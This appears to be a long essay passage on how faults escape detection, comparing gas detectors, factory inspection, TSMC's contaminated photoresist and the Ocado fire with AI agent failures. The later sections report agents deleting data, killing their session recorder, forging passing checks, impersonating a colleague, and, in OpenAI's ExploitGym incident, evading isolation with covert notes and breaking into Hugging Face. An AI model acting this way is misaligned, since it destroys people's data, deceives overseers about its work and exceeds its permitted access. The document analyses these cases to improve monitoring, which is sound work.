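Each of the 1,270 releases that fixed detectors missed must have been found some other way, because it was reported. Somebody may have heard or smelled the gas, but a portable detector or a falling pressure reading could also have revealed it. So people found at most 1,270 releases with their own senses and without a fixed detector.

Detectors miss releases for simple physical reasons. HSE's *Acoustic leak detection* explains that a conventional detector triggers an alarm only if gas reaches it in sufficient concentration, and that in a well-ventilated area the wind may carry the gas elsewhere. HSE's *Fire and Gas Detection* adds that fog and low sunlight affect many gas detectors, and that they do not seem able to detect oil mist at all. These two HSE pages put the detection rate at 65% and about 60%, somewhat above the 51.5%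 for the whole period. Hilditch and McNay found that the rate for significant releases fell from about 70% in 1993 to an average of about 50% over the last 15 years of the data.

Detectors did much better in experiments. In 64 simulated releases, detectors spaced five metres apart found 62, or 97%. Hilditch and McNay then examined 27 detector layouts from 18 real platforms. Only 12 layouts used this spacing, and only five of those covered at least 80% of the area. Poor placement may therefore explain many of the misses, but they could not test this because the database does not include the detector layout at each leak site.

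The detectors missed over a third of the major releases, though people in the industry say the missed releases were mostly too small to matter. They also say that people working near most of the missed leaks raised the alarm before enough gas had reached a detector. Hilditch and McNay found no support for this in a preliminary review, but they left the full analysis for later. If they are right, people near the leak found fewer of the missed releases than the industry believes.

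The way operators reported leaks may also have distorted the figures, probably in the detectors' favour. Bruce explains that a detector alarm alone made a leak reportable. A leak that someone merely smelled was reportable only if it had some other consequence, such as a stoppage or action to prevent a fire. Leaks that neither people nor detectors picked up are missing from the data. The detailed form was also voluntary at first, and Hilditch and McNay thought some of the data looked unnatural when plotted. The database is good evidence that detectors miss many leaks, but weaker evidence of how well people find them.

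Even a mediocre observer can be valuable if they miss different things than the instruments do. Suppose detectors miss half of all leaks and the people on a platform also miss half. If the two sets of misses are unrelated, people and detectors together miss only a quarter, and removing the people doubles the number of undetected leaks. If both miss the same leaks, removing the people makes no difference. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, because tiny leaks are hard for both to find, but a person can walk around and hear gas escaping when the wind is blowing it away from the sensors.

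Instruments can detect some of what people notice, but only after engineers realise which cue is worth measuring. For example, HSE encourages companies to combine conventional gas detectors with acoustic ones, which pick up the sound of a leak and don't need the gas to reach them.

### People who are told only to watch

Paying someone to watch the machines is not enough. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with work they do badly. Designers automate a task because they consider the operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to check that the automatic system is working. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can concentrate for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

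That limit came from research on vigilance. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. It moved in small, regular steps, and they had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour.

An alarm can monitor the process in place of an operator, but Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Operators also lose their skill when they rarely control the process themselves, yet they have to take over from the automatic system when something unusual has happened, which is when they need the most skill.

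This is consistent with the evidence for incidental detection, because the people were doing different things. A machinist who hears a bad bearing is busy with a varied job, and the nuclear operators kept finding things to adjust and follow up, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had nothing to do but wait. A firm that replaces ten machinists with one person watching a bank of screens has probably lost most of what the ten used to notice. Programmers who let an agent approve its own actions and intend to watch it may miss problems for the same reason.

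Incidental detection is also unreliable because, unlike a good sensor, it depends on who happens to walk past, whether they recognise the sound and whether they tell anyone.

### Gray failure

Software monitors also miss faults. In a gray failure, part of a system gets worse while the programs that check its health detect no problem. For example, a server might answer a routine check every few seconds while customers' requests to it go unanswered. Huang and colleagues, who introduced the concept in 2017, called the underlying problem differential observability, meaning that a fault affects the application that depends on a component but the monitor watching that component doesn't detect it. Similarly, a gas detector can work correctly and still miss a leak if it is upwind of the gas.

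In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026), an independent researcher, applied this idea to AI agents. Wu studied a self-built personal assistant that had run continuously on a single Mac since early March 2026. It connected language models from eight providers to WhatsApp and Discord. It also ran about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which read stored notes and sent Wu a daily digest or analysis. By June, the system had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on rules and settings.

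Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 silent failures in the live system and sorted them by how the error had escaped notice:

| Class | How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Platform quirks | Correct code met a computer or app that behaved unexpectedly | 1 | A messaging app folded away the rest of any message longer than about 4,000 characters |
| B. Wrong assumptions | The code and its tests shared a false belief about the live system | 4 | A program looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
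| C. Swallowed errors | One part of the system discarded an error or removed its cause | 5 | A digest failed two days running, with an alert that gave no usable reason |
| D. Fabrication | The system turned an error into believable false content | 4 | An error message became an industry report |
| E. Missed steps and blind tools | Nobody completed a step, or a diagnostic tool could not see the fault | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

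The agent itself caused one of the class E incidents. After finishing a task, it wrote "task complete" in a file with an ordinary-looking name. But the system reserved that file, and any text in it triggered an instruction for the model to reply with a standard code when nothing needed attention. The model then answered every message with this code, which another program removed before delivery, as designed, so the user got no replies for 13 hours. Wu then blocked the agent from writing to such files.

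Wu reports that failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, though the paper also describes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed. The longest failure probably did not go unnoticed for the full 60 days. In that case, backups failed because the Mac's security settings blocked scheduled programs from reaching an external drive. Wu rejected six explanations over several weeks and elsewhere calls the episode a 60-day investigation, so somebody must have known about the problem for much of that time.

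The investigation took so long partly because the same security settings blocked the diagnostic tools. The tools returned an empty result whether a search found nothing or was blocked, and Wu's procedure recorded empty results as normal. Afterwards, Wu made the tools record blocked searches separately.

Wu found that the failures that went unnoticed longest came from simple parts that did not fit together, such as a program and the place where it had been installed. Each part could pass its own tests, but no test covered the combination. In Wu's experience, finding a silent failure took 10 to 100 times as long as repairing it.

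### How an error message became an industry report

The clearest example of fabrication began with a malformed character. A nightly job searched about 290 notes for connections between different subjects. In the first stage, a language model picked out interesting points from the notes. In the second, a model combined them into an analysis for the user.

One note contained copied text with an invalid character. The program that prepared the request to the model crashed on this character halfway through writing, so it sent an incomplete request. The receiving program rejected the request as badly formed, with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

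So far this was an ordinary fault, and the program recorded the error. But it wrote its log messages to the same output channel as its results. The next program treated everything on that channel as results and saved the error messages in the store meant for interesting points from the notes.

The second-stage model therefore received error messages with instructions to find a common theme. It wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", but there was no crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

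Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". In an ordinary gray failure, the monitor gets no sign of trouble. Here, the user also received apparent evidence that the job had worked. The report would have passed checks of its arrival time and grammar. A person could spot the problem only by knowing something about Hugging Face or looking up the story, so people are less likely to notice it by chance than they are to notice a broken die, which leaves visible scrap.

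The most important repair, a three-character change, sent the log messages to the separate channel that programs normally use for errors, so that they could no longer mix with the results. Wu also cleaned up invalid characters and told the models not to invent facts. In one job, the kinds of unsupported claim these instructions targeted fell by 53% to 92%, but Wu treats the instructions only as a last line of defence.

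Two of the other three fabrications also involved a model. One digest announced a software version that had never been released. In a chat, the assistant mixed up an old system alert with an unrelated question and told the user to change the computer's security settings. The fourth fabrication came from an ordinary script. After the model failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that the model had succeeded. Conventional software can therefore produce a simple version of fabrication, although Wu describes it as specific to systems with language models.

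### Who noticed

People found about 70% of Wu's silent failures by reading what the system had sent them. Their complaints were simple, for example that a digest looked shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived. Wu then set aside half an hour a week to look at the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and kept finding more failures this way than the automatic checks did.

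This is close to incidental detection, since a person reading a digest usually reads it for its contents. The weekly session was deliberate, but the observer had several things to consider, including how noisy the alerts were and how much information the messages held, so the task was more varied than waiting for a pointer to jump.

Wu counted only failures that the automatic checks had missed, so the 70% doesn't show that people are better than tests at finding faults. The offshore figures allow a fairer comparison because they include the leaks that the detectors found. Wu acknowledges that the 70% has this selection effect, is approximate, and may reflect an unusually attentive operator. A company with thousands of agents is unlikely to have anyone reading every message so closely.

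Wu also tried having a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code. But one of those bugs had the same kind of cause as the class B failures. An error in how the model sampled text also led it to report wrongly that a message had been cut short. In terms of the offshore example, a second monitor helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first.

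The study has other limitations. It covers one system on one computer for eight weeks. Two operators, Wu and Anthropic's model Claude, classified the incidents without an outside check. Claude also helped to build the system, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper. Wu has published the reports and the code, so other researchers can check the counts. The study leaves out failures that nobody had noticed by June, and some of them may have lasted longer than any it includes.

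### Testing the guards

Partway through the study, Wu checked whether the existing audit, a daily run of checks on rules and settings, could have caught each of the first 15 incidents beforehand. It could not have fully caught any of them, though it might have given partial warning of two. A score near zero was almost inevitable, because Wu had selected incidents that the checks had missed. The reason for the misses is more revealing: in 12 of the 15 cases, no check covered that kind of problem.

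Wu then judged that, for 13 of the 15 incidents, the checks added afterward would at least partly prevent the same kind of failure. Wu did not count failures the checks had actually stopped, but the judgment fits Wu's conclusion that audits are much better at preventing repeats than at predicting new problems. The engineers Jaikumar studied in Japan improved their machines in a similar way, by removing one cause of stoppages after another.

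Fixing a mistake did not always stop it from happening again. Wu fixed a program that was missing a required line, and two days later an automatic editing tool introduced the same mistake into eight other programs. Written rules helped only if people remembered them. Wu also turned some lessons into automatic searches of the whole codebase, and none of those mistakes was recorded again, although the oldest search had been running for a few months at most.

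A check can also fail silently. Wu tested each new check by introducing the fault it was supposed to catch, seeing whether the check caught it, and then undoing the damage. Once, a new check did not react, and Wu discovered that 67 existing checks had their code in a field with the wrong name. They had been running an empty instruction for months and passing every time.

In a larger exercise, Wu tried 16 kinds of sabotage, ten based on earlier incidents and six on suspected weak points. The system caught all 16 only after Wu added checks for the ones it had missed at first. Engineers can test a gas detector similarly by releasing a little gas next to it. That shows the sensor and its alarm work, but not that the detector is where the next leak will be. Sabotage has the same limit, because Wu could introduce only faults that somebody had already thought of.

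## Faulty work that looks finished

An unnoticed fault does more damage when production continues. A jammed conveyor stops the line, so it ruins only the few parts caught in it. A machine that has drifted slightly out of adjustment keeps running at full speed and may produce nothing but scrap until somebody inspects a part.

### How many bad parts to expect

Suppose a fault starts at a random moment and spoils every unit from then on, and staff inspect one unit after every n that the machine makes. The fault is equally likely to start at any point between two inspections, so the machine makes n/2 bad units on average before the next one. If it keeps running while staff wait for the result, it makes another w bad units during the wait:

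average number of bad units = n/2 + w

A machine that makes 60 units an hour and is inspected every eight hours makes 480 units between inspections (n). A fault spoils an average of 240 units (n/2) before the next inspection. If the result takes two hours to arrive, the machine makes another 120 bad units (w), which brings the average to 360. In the worst case, the fault starts just after an inspection and spoils 600.

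| Time between inspections | Bad units with a 2-hour wait | Bad units with an instant result |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 360 | 240 |
| 4 hours | 240 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 150 | 30 |
| Every unit inspected | about 120 | about 0 |

When inspection results are slow, inspecting more often helps only up to a point. Inspecting every unit instead of one every eight hours would mean 480 times as many inspections, but the machine would still make 120 bad units while staff waited for a result.

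The formula also assumes that inspection always reveals the fault. If each inspection has a chance p of revealing it, the fault goes unnoticed for (1 − p)/p extra inspections on average, and each of these adds another n units. A mild fault can therefore spoil more units than a severe one. If a fault spoils only one unit in 100, staff who inspect a single unit have a 1% chance of catching it. In the example, the machine would run for about 33 days before anyone found the fault, and would make about 480 bad units, compared with 360 for a fault that spoils every unit. The 480 would be scattered among some 47,000 good units.

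### TSMC's contaminated photoresist

TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest contract chipmaker, had a very expensive fault of this kind in January 2019. Chipmakers spread photoresist, a light-sensitive liquid, over a silicon wafer before projecting a circuit pattern onto it. In a statement that February, TSMC (2019) said that one component in a batch of photoresist had been treated abnormally, which created a foreign polymer in the liquid. The polymer damaged wafers for 12- and 16-nanometre chips at Fab 14B, a plant in Tainan.

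No machine broke down, and TSMC noticed the problem later, when the wafers' yield (the share of chips that work) fell below normal. According to the Taipei Times (2019), TSMC identified the low yield on 19 January, then traced it to the photoresist and stopped using the batch. TSMC had worked with the supplier for years and called it "well-performing".

TSMC's statements don't give the date when it started using the batch, so the time to detection is unknown. According to *台积电晶圆异常事件点评* (耿, 2019), a Chinese stockbroker's note, the defect could not be found during processing and only showed up in electrical tests afterwards. The note is weak evidence, but it fits TSMC's own account. A wafer takes weeks to pass through a fab, so by the time a defect shows up in the final tests, many more wafers behind the first one are already spoiled. These wafers are part of w in the formula. Testing more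 of the finished wafers would hardly have reduced their number, but testing the liquid on arrival could have prevented the damage.

The number of scrapped wafers is also uncertain. Chang and Hsu (2019), in *Sub standard raw materials responsible for low yield rate*, attributed an early figure of more than 10,000 to TSMC. Shilov (2019), in *TSMC’s Fab 14B Photoresist Material Incident*, cited press reports of between 10,000 and 30,000 and wrote that TSMC had confirmed neither number. Even 30,000 looks too low. TSMC put the effect on its first-quarter revenue at about US$550 million, which would be more than $18,000 per wafer. McLellan (2019), in *TSMC*, gave the company's total capacity as over 12 million wafers a year, and its revenue that quarter was $7.1 billion, or roughly $2,400 per wafer of quarterly capacity. Advanced wafers sell for more than average and the fabs were not full, but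 this probably doesn't explain a sevenfold difference.

Most of the $550 million was delayed revenue. TSMC expected to make replacement wafers in the second quarter and recover about the same amount. Its annual report puts the actual loss at NT$3.4 billion, or about US$110 million. The same page reports that a more obvious fault, a computer virus that disabled some production tools for up to three days in August 2018, cost NT$2.6 billion. The bad batch of liquid cost about 30% more, although the machines kept running.

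TSMC also took time to learn how large the problem was. In late January it still expected to meet its revenue forecast for the quarter. By 15 February it had assessed all the affected wafers, decided to scrap more than it had first estimated, and lowered the forecast by $300 million. After finding a silent fault, a company still has to work out which products are bad.

TSMC added most of its new checks earlier in production. In Thomson Reuters' *Q1 2019 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2019), TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, listed better tests of incoming materials, tighter quality certification with suppliers, and more monitoring on and off the production line. TSMC's annual report adds that the company put material checks at critical points of the line and told suppliers to monitor their own processes statistically. McLellan reported a talk in which J. K. Wang,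 TSMC's head of fab operations, described software that looks for gradual drifts, sudden shifts and differences between tools. If measurements vary too much across a wafer, TSMC now stops the tool and fixes it.

TSMC's fabs are highly automated, but they have engineers on duty, so an empty building did not cause this failure. Nobody could see or smell a trace of the wrong polymer in a liquid from a trusted supplier, and more people would probably not have prevented the failure.

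### What happens after an agent's first mistake

People often inspect only an agent's finished result, so no one checks the work during the run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens during runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, using 2,518 logs from three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a way of grading the result. Of these runs, 1,851 were command-line tasks, 565 were repairs to real software projects and 102 were analyses of biological data. The agents used various models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and several open Chinese models.

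A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given the evidence available at the time, and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on which step it was, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Rahman and colleagues found a first mistake in about 1,120 runs. The agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of these runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because the computer had returned an error message. Without one, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. People marked the mistakes, but AI models read the agent's later reasoning to judge whether it had noticed. The researchers call the findings on recovery and noticing "directional",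 meaning that the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

The figures also don't cover every failure. Another 588 runs, 43% of all those that failed, went wrong without any single decisive mistake.

A wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. In software repair, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. On the command line, it rose from 5.3% to 58.1%.

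Part of this increase probably comes from differences between tasks, as with METR's success curves. Wrong steps are more common in hard tasks, where the next step was already more likely to be wrong. But AI judges also classified many mistakes as consequences of earlier ones. These became more common as the runs went on, while fresh errors fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

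The streaks of wrong steps were usually short. If the chance of another wrong step stays at 58%, a streak lasts about 2.4 steps on average. If it stays at 40%, the average is about 1.7. The agent then returns to steps that are reasonable given the information it has, but that information may be false, or the agent may be working on a file it has already damaged. This helps explain why about 84% of the failed software and command-line runs ended on a step that looked correct. Anyone who read only the end of the log would usually have seen nothing wrong.

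The timing of the first mistake also matters. The inspection formula assumes that a fault starts at a random moment, so on average half the interval remains. In the failed software runs that Rahman and colleagues selected for a benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 14 and the median run had 23 steps. In the command-line runs, the median first mistake came at step 7 and the median run had 24 steps, so a typical agent there did most of its work after its first mistake.

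### Why software agents recover more often

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the command-line tasks. The overall rate was 30.5%, close to the command-line rate, because about three-quarters of the runs with a first mistake were on the command line. Agents did better on the software tasks even though they overlooked 76% of their mistakes there, while agents on the command line usually noticed theirs.

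Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A software project usually comes with tests. An agent that edits the wrong function may not detect the mistake itself, but a failing test or an error report sends it back to the code, and a passing test confirms the repair. In command-line tasks, which range from data analysis to setting up servers, the agent often has no comparable way to confirm a repair, so it may detect that something is wrong and still be unable to fix it.

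Within each kind of task, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to whether an agent recovered from it. Software agents recovered about three-quarters of the time either way, and command-line agents recovered 18% of the time when they had noticed and 16% when they had not. This suggests that telling an agent to reflect on its work will do little unless it can also check its repairs.

The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. Besides feedback, the two groups of tasks differ in difficulty and in the mistakes agents are likely to make. A direct comparison would give agents the same tasks with and without the tests and error reports. Relying on tests is also risky because an agent can pass them without doing the job, so some teams use scenarios the agent hasn't seen.

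### Damage in runs that passed

A run can also reach the right result and do harm on the way. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build then worked, so the benchmark scored the task as solved. Another agent killed the process that was recording its session, and that run passed too.

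AI judges searched all the runs for unsafe actions, and the main judge found 65. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13). In 97% of cases, the agent did not acknowledge any risk.

Irreversible, destructive actions were rare in runs that passed, occurring in between 3 and 14 of about 1,150 solved runs, depending on the judge. That rate, roughly 0.3% to 1.2%, would be low for defective gears but high for lost databases. Inspecting only the requested result would miss all of these actions because the damage is elsewhere. The step-by-step labels were also a poor guide to safety. Of the unsafe actions, 54% were in steps marked correct, since an action can accomplish the task and still do harm, as when an agent frees up disk space by deleting someone's data.

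Some agents also faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check to expose them.

### Models that look for the mistake

Rahman and colleagues also tested whether six other general-purpose AI models could find the first mistake in each failed run in TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 of their labelled runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding 26.8% of first mistakes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best on command-line runs, finding 32.3%. On the much shorter science runs, GPT-5.5 found 63.2%. The models often came close. GPT-5.5, for example, landed within three steps of the mistake in about half of the software and command-line runs.

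Judging whether a run failed at all is easier, but the models did this unevenly. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but the published figures imply that it also raised false alarms on about 55% of the sound runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised false alarms on only about 17% but missed 68% of the failures. GPT-5.5 had the best combined score (F1, which balances precision against the share of failures caught), at 69.9%, but a judge that called every run a failure would have scored 67.5%.

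Rahman and colleagues then trained a model, Scout, to do this one job. Scout has four billion parameters, far fewer than most leading models. It first learned from about 1,900 runs with written explanations of why each step was right or wrong. It then practised, with rewards for matching the human-verified labels.

The reward's design mattered because most steps in a run are correct. If the reward had averaged Scout's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong ones, Scout could have scored half marks by approving everything. On failed runs, the researchers instead multiplied the two accuracies, so approving everything scored zero for the steps. A factory inspector paid by the number of parts passed would be similarly tempted to approve them all.

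Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger models, including on the science runs, which its training did not cover. It also helped choose between attempts. On 89 command-line tasks with five attempts each, picking the one Scout rated highest gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks and 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. On software repair the gain was small, from 75.6% to 78.0%.

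This is good evidence that a cheap, specialised monitor can beat an expensive general one, though newer general models may do better than the six in the test. But choosing between attempts works only when the company can discard the rest, as it can with versions of a program but not with payments to a supplier. For work that can't be discarded, a monitor would have to catch the mistake during the run. Rahman and colleagues propose this use for Scout but did not test it.

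### Evidence that agents ignored

The information needed to catch a mistake during a run may already be in the log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require research. In 68 of the runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed.

The agents acted on this evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In 60 runs (88%), an agent either received it but never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on regardless (19 runs). In one case, an agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

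Wang and colleagues recorded 34 runs in which the agents responded to a problem, usually with a retry or a new plan, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. Restarting from an earlier point would not reliably help either, because in 56 runs the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and a restarted agent would have repeated it.

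Agents in general probably use contrary evidence more often than seven times in 68, because the sample contains only failed runs, and an agent that notices such evidence and acts on it may well succeed. Hindsight may also make the evidence look clearer than it was. An AI model, Claude, did all the labelling, and no human checked its judgments on evidence. In the 88 runs where a human had earlier labelled the step where the error began, Claude's label was within one step of the human's 59% of the time.

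One finding came from a simple text search rather than Claude's judgment. In 25 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the agent in charge. The surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, much like the script behind Wu's weekly review. The people who first labelled these failures blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25 runs.

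TSMC had to add measurements because its existing ones revealed the polymer too late. In most of these runs, the necessary measurement already existed, but nothing in the system compared it with the agent's belief and stopped the work when the two disagreed.

### From benchmarks to real work

Failures are easier to find in a benchmark than in a company. Rahman and colleagues knew which runs had failed because each task had a way to grade the result. A company often gives an agent a job because nobody has worked out the answer yet. Of the failed runs, 84% ended on a step that looked correct, and without a grader many of these might have passed as finished work.

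None of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied changed a system that other people share, so the consequences also stayed inside the test. They describe one run from another benchmark, set in a simulated software company, in which the agent did change a shared system. The agent needed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have corrected its belief about whom it had asked, but would have left the wrong name in the company's directory.

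Real work may also have safeguards that a benchmark lacks, such as a customer who complains about a wrong bill or a colleague who asks why the directory lists two Alex Turners. A manager therefore can't learn from these runs how long a mistake would last in an actual office, or how often agents make destructive mistakes on the jobs a careful company would give them.

Both studies also treated each run separately, whereas a company may give an agent the same kind of job hundreds of times. A wrong rule in the agent's standing instructions would then spoil every job that uses it, as the bad photoresist did. If the agent processed 60 invoices an hour, and an accountant checked one every eight hours and took two hours to reply, the agent would get 360 invoices wrong on average before anyone corrected the rule.

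## Alarms that reach nobody or that nobody acts on

An alarm prevents damage only if somebody acts on it in time. Five things have to happen in order: a sensor detects the fault, a signal leaves the sensor, a recipient notices the signal, the recipient decides what to do, and the action takes effect. Each link takes time, and the alarm helps only if the delays add up to less than the time the harm needs:

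sensor + signal + recipient + decision + action < time until the harm is done

The first three delays make up the time to detection.

Suppose a bearing starts to overheat in an empty plant at night and will seize after 60 minutes. It takes 10 minutes to get hot enough to trigger the alarm, and the text message takes one minute to arrive. The operator at home takes nine minutes to wake up and read it, 10 minutes to decide that the reading is real, and 40 minutes to drive in. The operator therefore arrives after 70 minutes, 10 minutes after the bearing has seized. Even if the sensor reacted instantly, the operator would arrive only as the bearing seized. If the operator could stop the machine by phone, they would not have to drive in first, which would save 40 minutes.

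Links can also fail completely. If each of the five links works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works 77% of the time. Making one link perfect raises that only to 81%. At General Motors' Hamtramck plant, the third link was weak because the computers produced more data than workers had time to read.

### The fire at Ocado's warehouse in Andover

Ocado, a British online grocer, lost a warehouse in Andover, England, to a fire in February 2019. At least 500 robots picked customers' shopping there, driving across the top of two grids full of goods, each about 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and 6 metres high. The grids were not designed for people to enter. But the warehouse was not a lights-out plant, and engineers were on site on the night of the fire.

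Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Ocado Fire Contributory Factors* (2019) gives the sequence of events, which investigators worked out partly from Ocado's security cameras:

| Time | Minutes since ignition | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:41 | 0 | An electrical arc starts a fire at a robot that is charging |
| 02:15 | 34 | An engineer sees the fire |
| 02:26 | 45 | The sprinklers come on |
| After 02:26 | | Staff turn the sprinklers off for five minutes, then on again |
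| About 02:45 | About 60 | Staff call the fire service |

The warehouse had an air-sampling system, which draws in air and tests it for smoke, to give early warning of a fire. The system did not detect this fire as designed, and the fire burned for about half an hour before the engineer saw it. People must also have found some of the offshore gas leaks after instruments missed them.

Staff decisions caused the rest of the delay, which was about as long as the delay from the failed detector. Staff tried to put the fire out themselves before calling the fire service. According to BAFSA, a British trade body for the sprinkler industry, they turned the sprinklers off, hoping to put out the rest of the fire themselves. They turned the sprinklers back on and called for help only when they found that the fire was still burning.

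Several hundred firefighters and support staff worked at the site over four days, but the building was a total loss. Nobody was hurt, though nearby residents had to leave their homes. On the second day, Ocado Group told investors in *Incident continued at Andover Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2019) that the fire "was not contained as we believed" and that part of the roof had collapsed. The BBC's *Andover Ocado warehouse fire* put the cost to the company at £100 million. Sharecast News' *Ocado says fire at distribution center puts 400 jobs at risk* reported that rebuilding would take at least two years and that almost half of the site's 850 employees might lose their jobs.

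Investigators found that a fault in a battery charging unit had set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to the BBC's *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. Ocado said it had taken steps to prevent a repeat, and by September it was planning research into how its systems could better prevent and detect fires. Better detection would have saved up to half an hour at Andover, but it would not have stopped staff from turning off the sprinklers.

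### Whether an earlier call would have saved the warehouse

The fire authority's two reports seem to disagree about whether the loss could have been prevented. In July the authority described the five minutes without sprinklers as a significant factor in their failure to control the fire, and said the hour's delay had made early firefighting impossible. But in September, Hampshire Fire and Rescue Authority's *Presentation* (2019) found it "difficult to envisage how this loss could have been prevented".

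The September report mainly assessed the firefighters. When they arrived, the fire was deep inside a dense store of goods, where they could not reach it, and they tried every method they had. It is plausible that nothing they did after arriving could have saved the building, but an earlier call, or sprinklers that stayed on, might still have made a difference.

BAFSA argued that the sprinklers could have kept the fire small for many hours. It has an interest in saying so, and the fire had already burned for 45 minutes when the sprinklers came on, so they might have failed to contain it anyway. It is therefore unclear how long the fire took to grow out of control. If it took less than 45 minutes, only a working detector or an earlier sighting could have saved the warehouse, but if it took longer, the decisions made after 02:15 also mattered.

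If the sprinklers had automatically triggered a call to the fire service, firefighters would have arrived perhaps 15 to 20 minutes sooner. Staff could still have tried to put the fire out, but their optimism about succeeding would not have delayed the call.

### Warnings at OpenAI from May to July 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had several warnings about its own agents before it understood what they were doing. Many of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI intended them to work separately and without internet access, but they left notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages. Some searched the internet for answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. An experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for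 most of the intrusion.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives the dates on which people or monitors noticed something:

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
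| 4–5 July | The server failed under the agents' activity, and a second alert followed | Responders took the server offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, realised its agents were probably responsible, and blocked the test |

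The break-in began about a week after the outage, two weeks after the June alert and more than six weeks after the May sighting. A fire leaves only minutes to respond, but here even a slow response would have been fast enough. The failure on 27 June was in deciding what to do, after the sensor had worked, the signal had arrived, and people had answered it and correctly traced its source.

OpenAI learned of its role largely by luck. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own computers, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) called the discovery "a stunning turn of events", since OpenAI had written to Hugging Face as a worried customer three days earlier. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (2026),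 the connection emerged when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because an attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's server, so it might have made the connection itself before long.

### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, criticizes the technical report for including no reasoning from employees. The criticism is fair because the remedy depends on the reason. OpenAI needs more staff if they were overworked, or a new rule if they had no authority to stop a test.

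One plausible reason is that ExploitGym measures whether agents can attack software, so signs of an attack may have looked like the test working normally.

Knowledge was also scattered around the company. One team had seen the message board in May, and responders had come across it in June. Combined with the later outage, these sightings would have revealed most of the problem, though no single warning was enough. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response didn't know about the board or what the agents' communication meant. They treated the outage as a security breach of one server, repaired it and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board.

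OpenAI's technical report says the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), published the same day, says they "should have". Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

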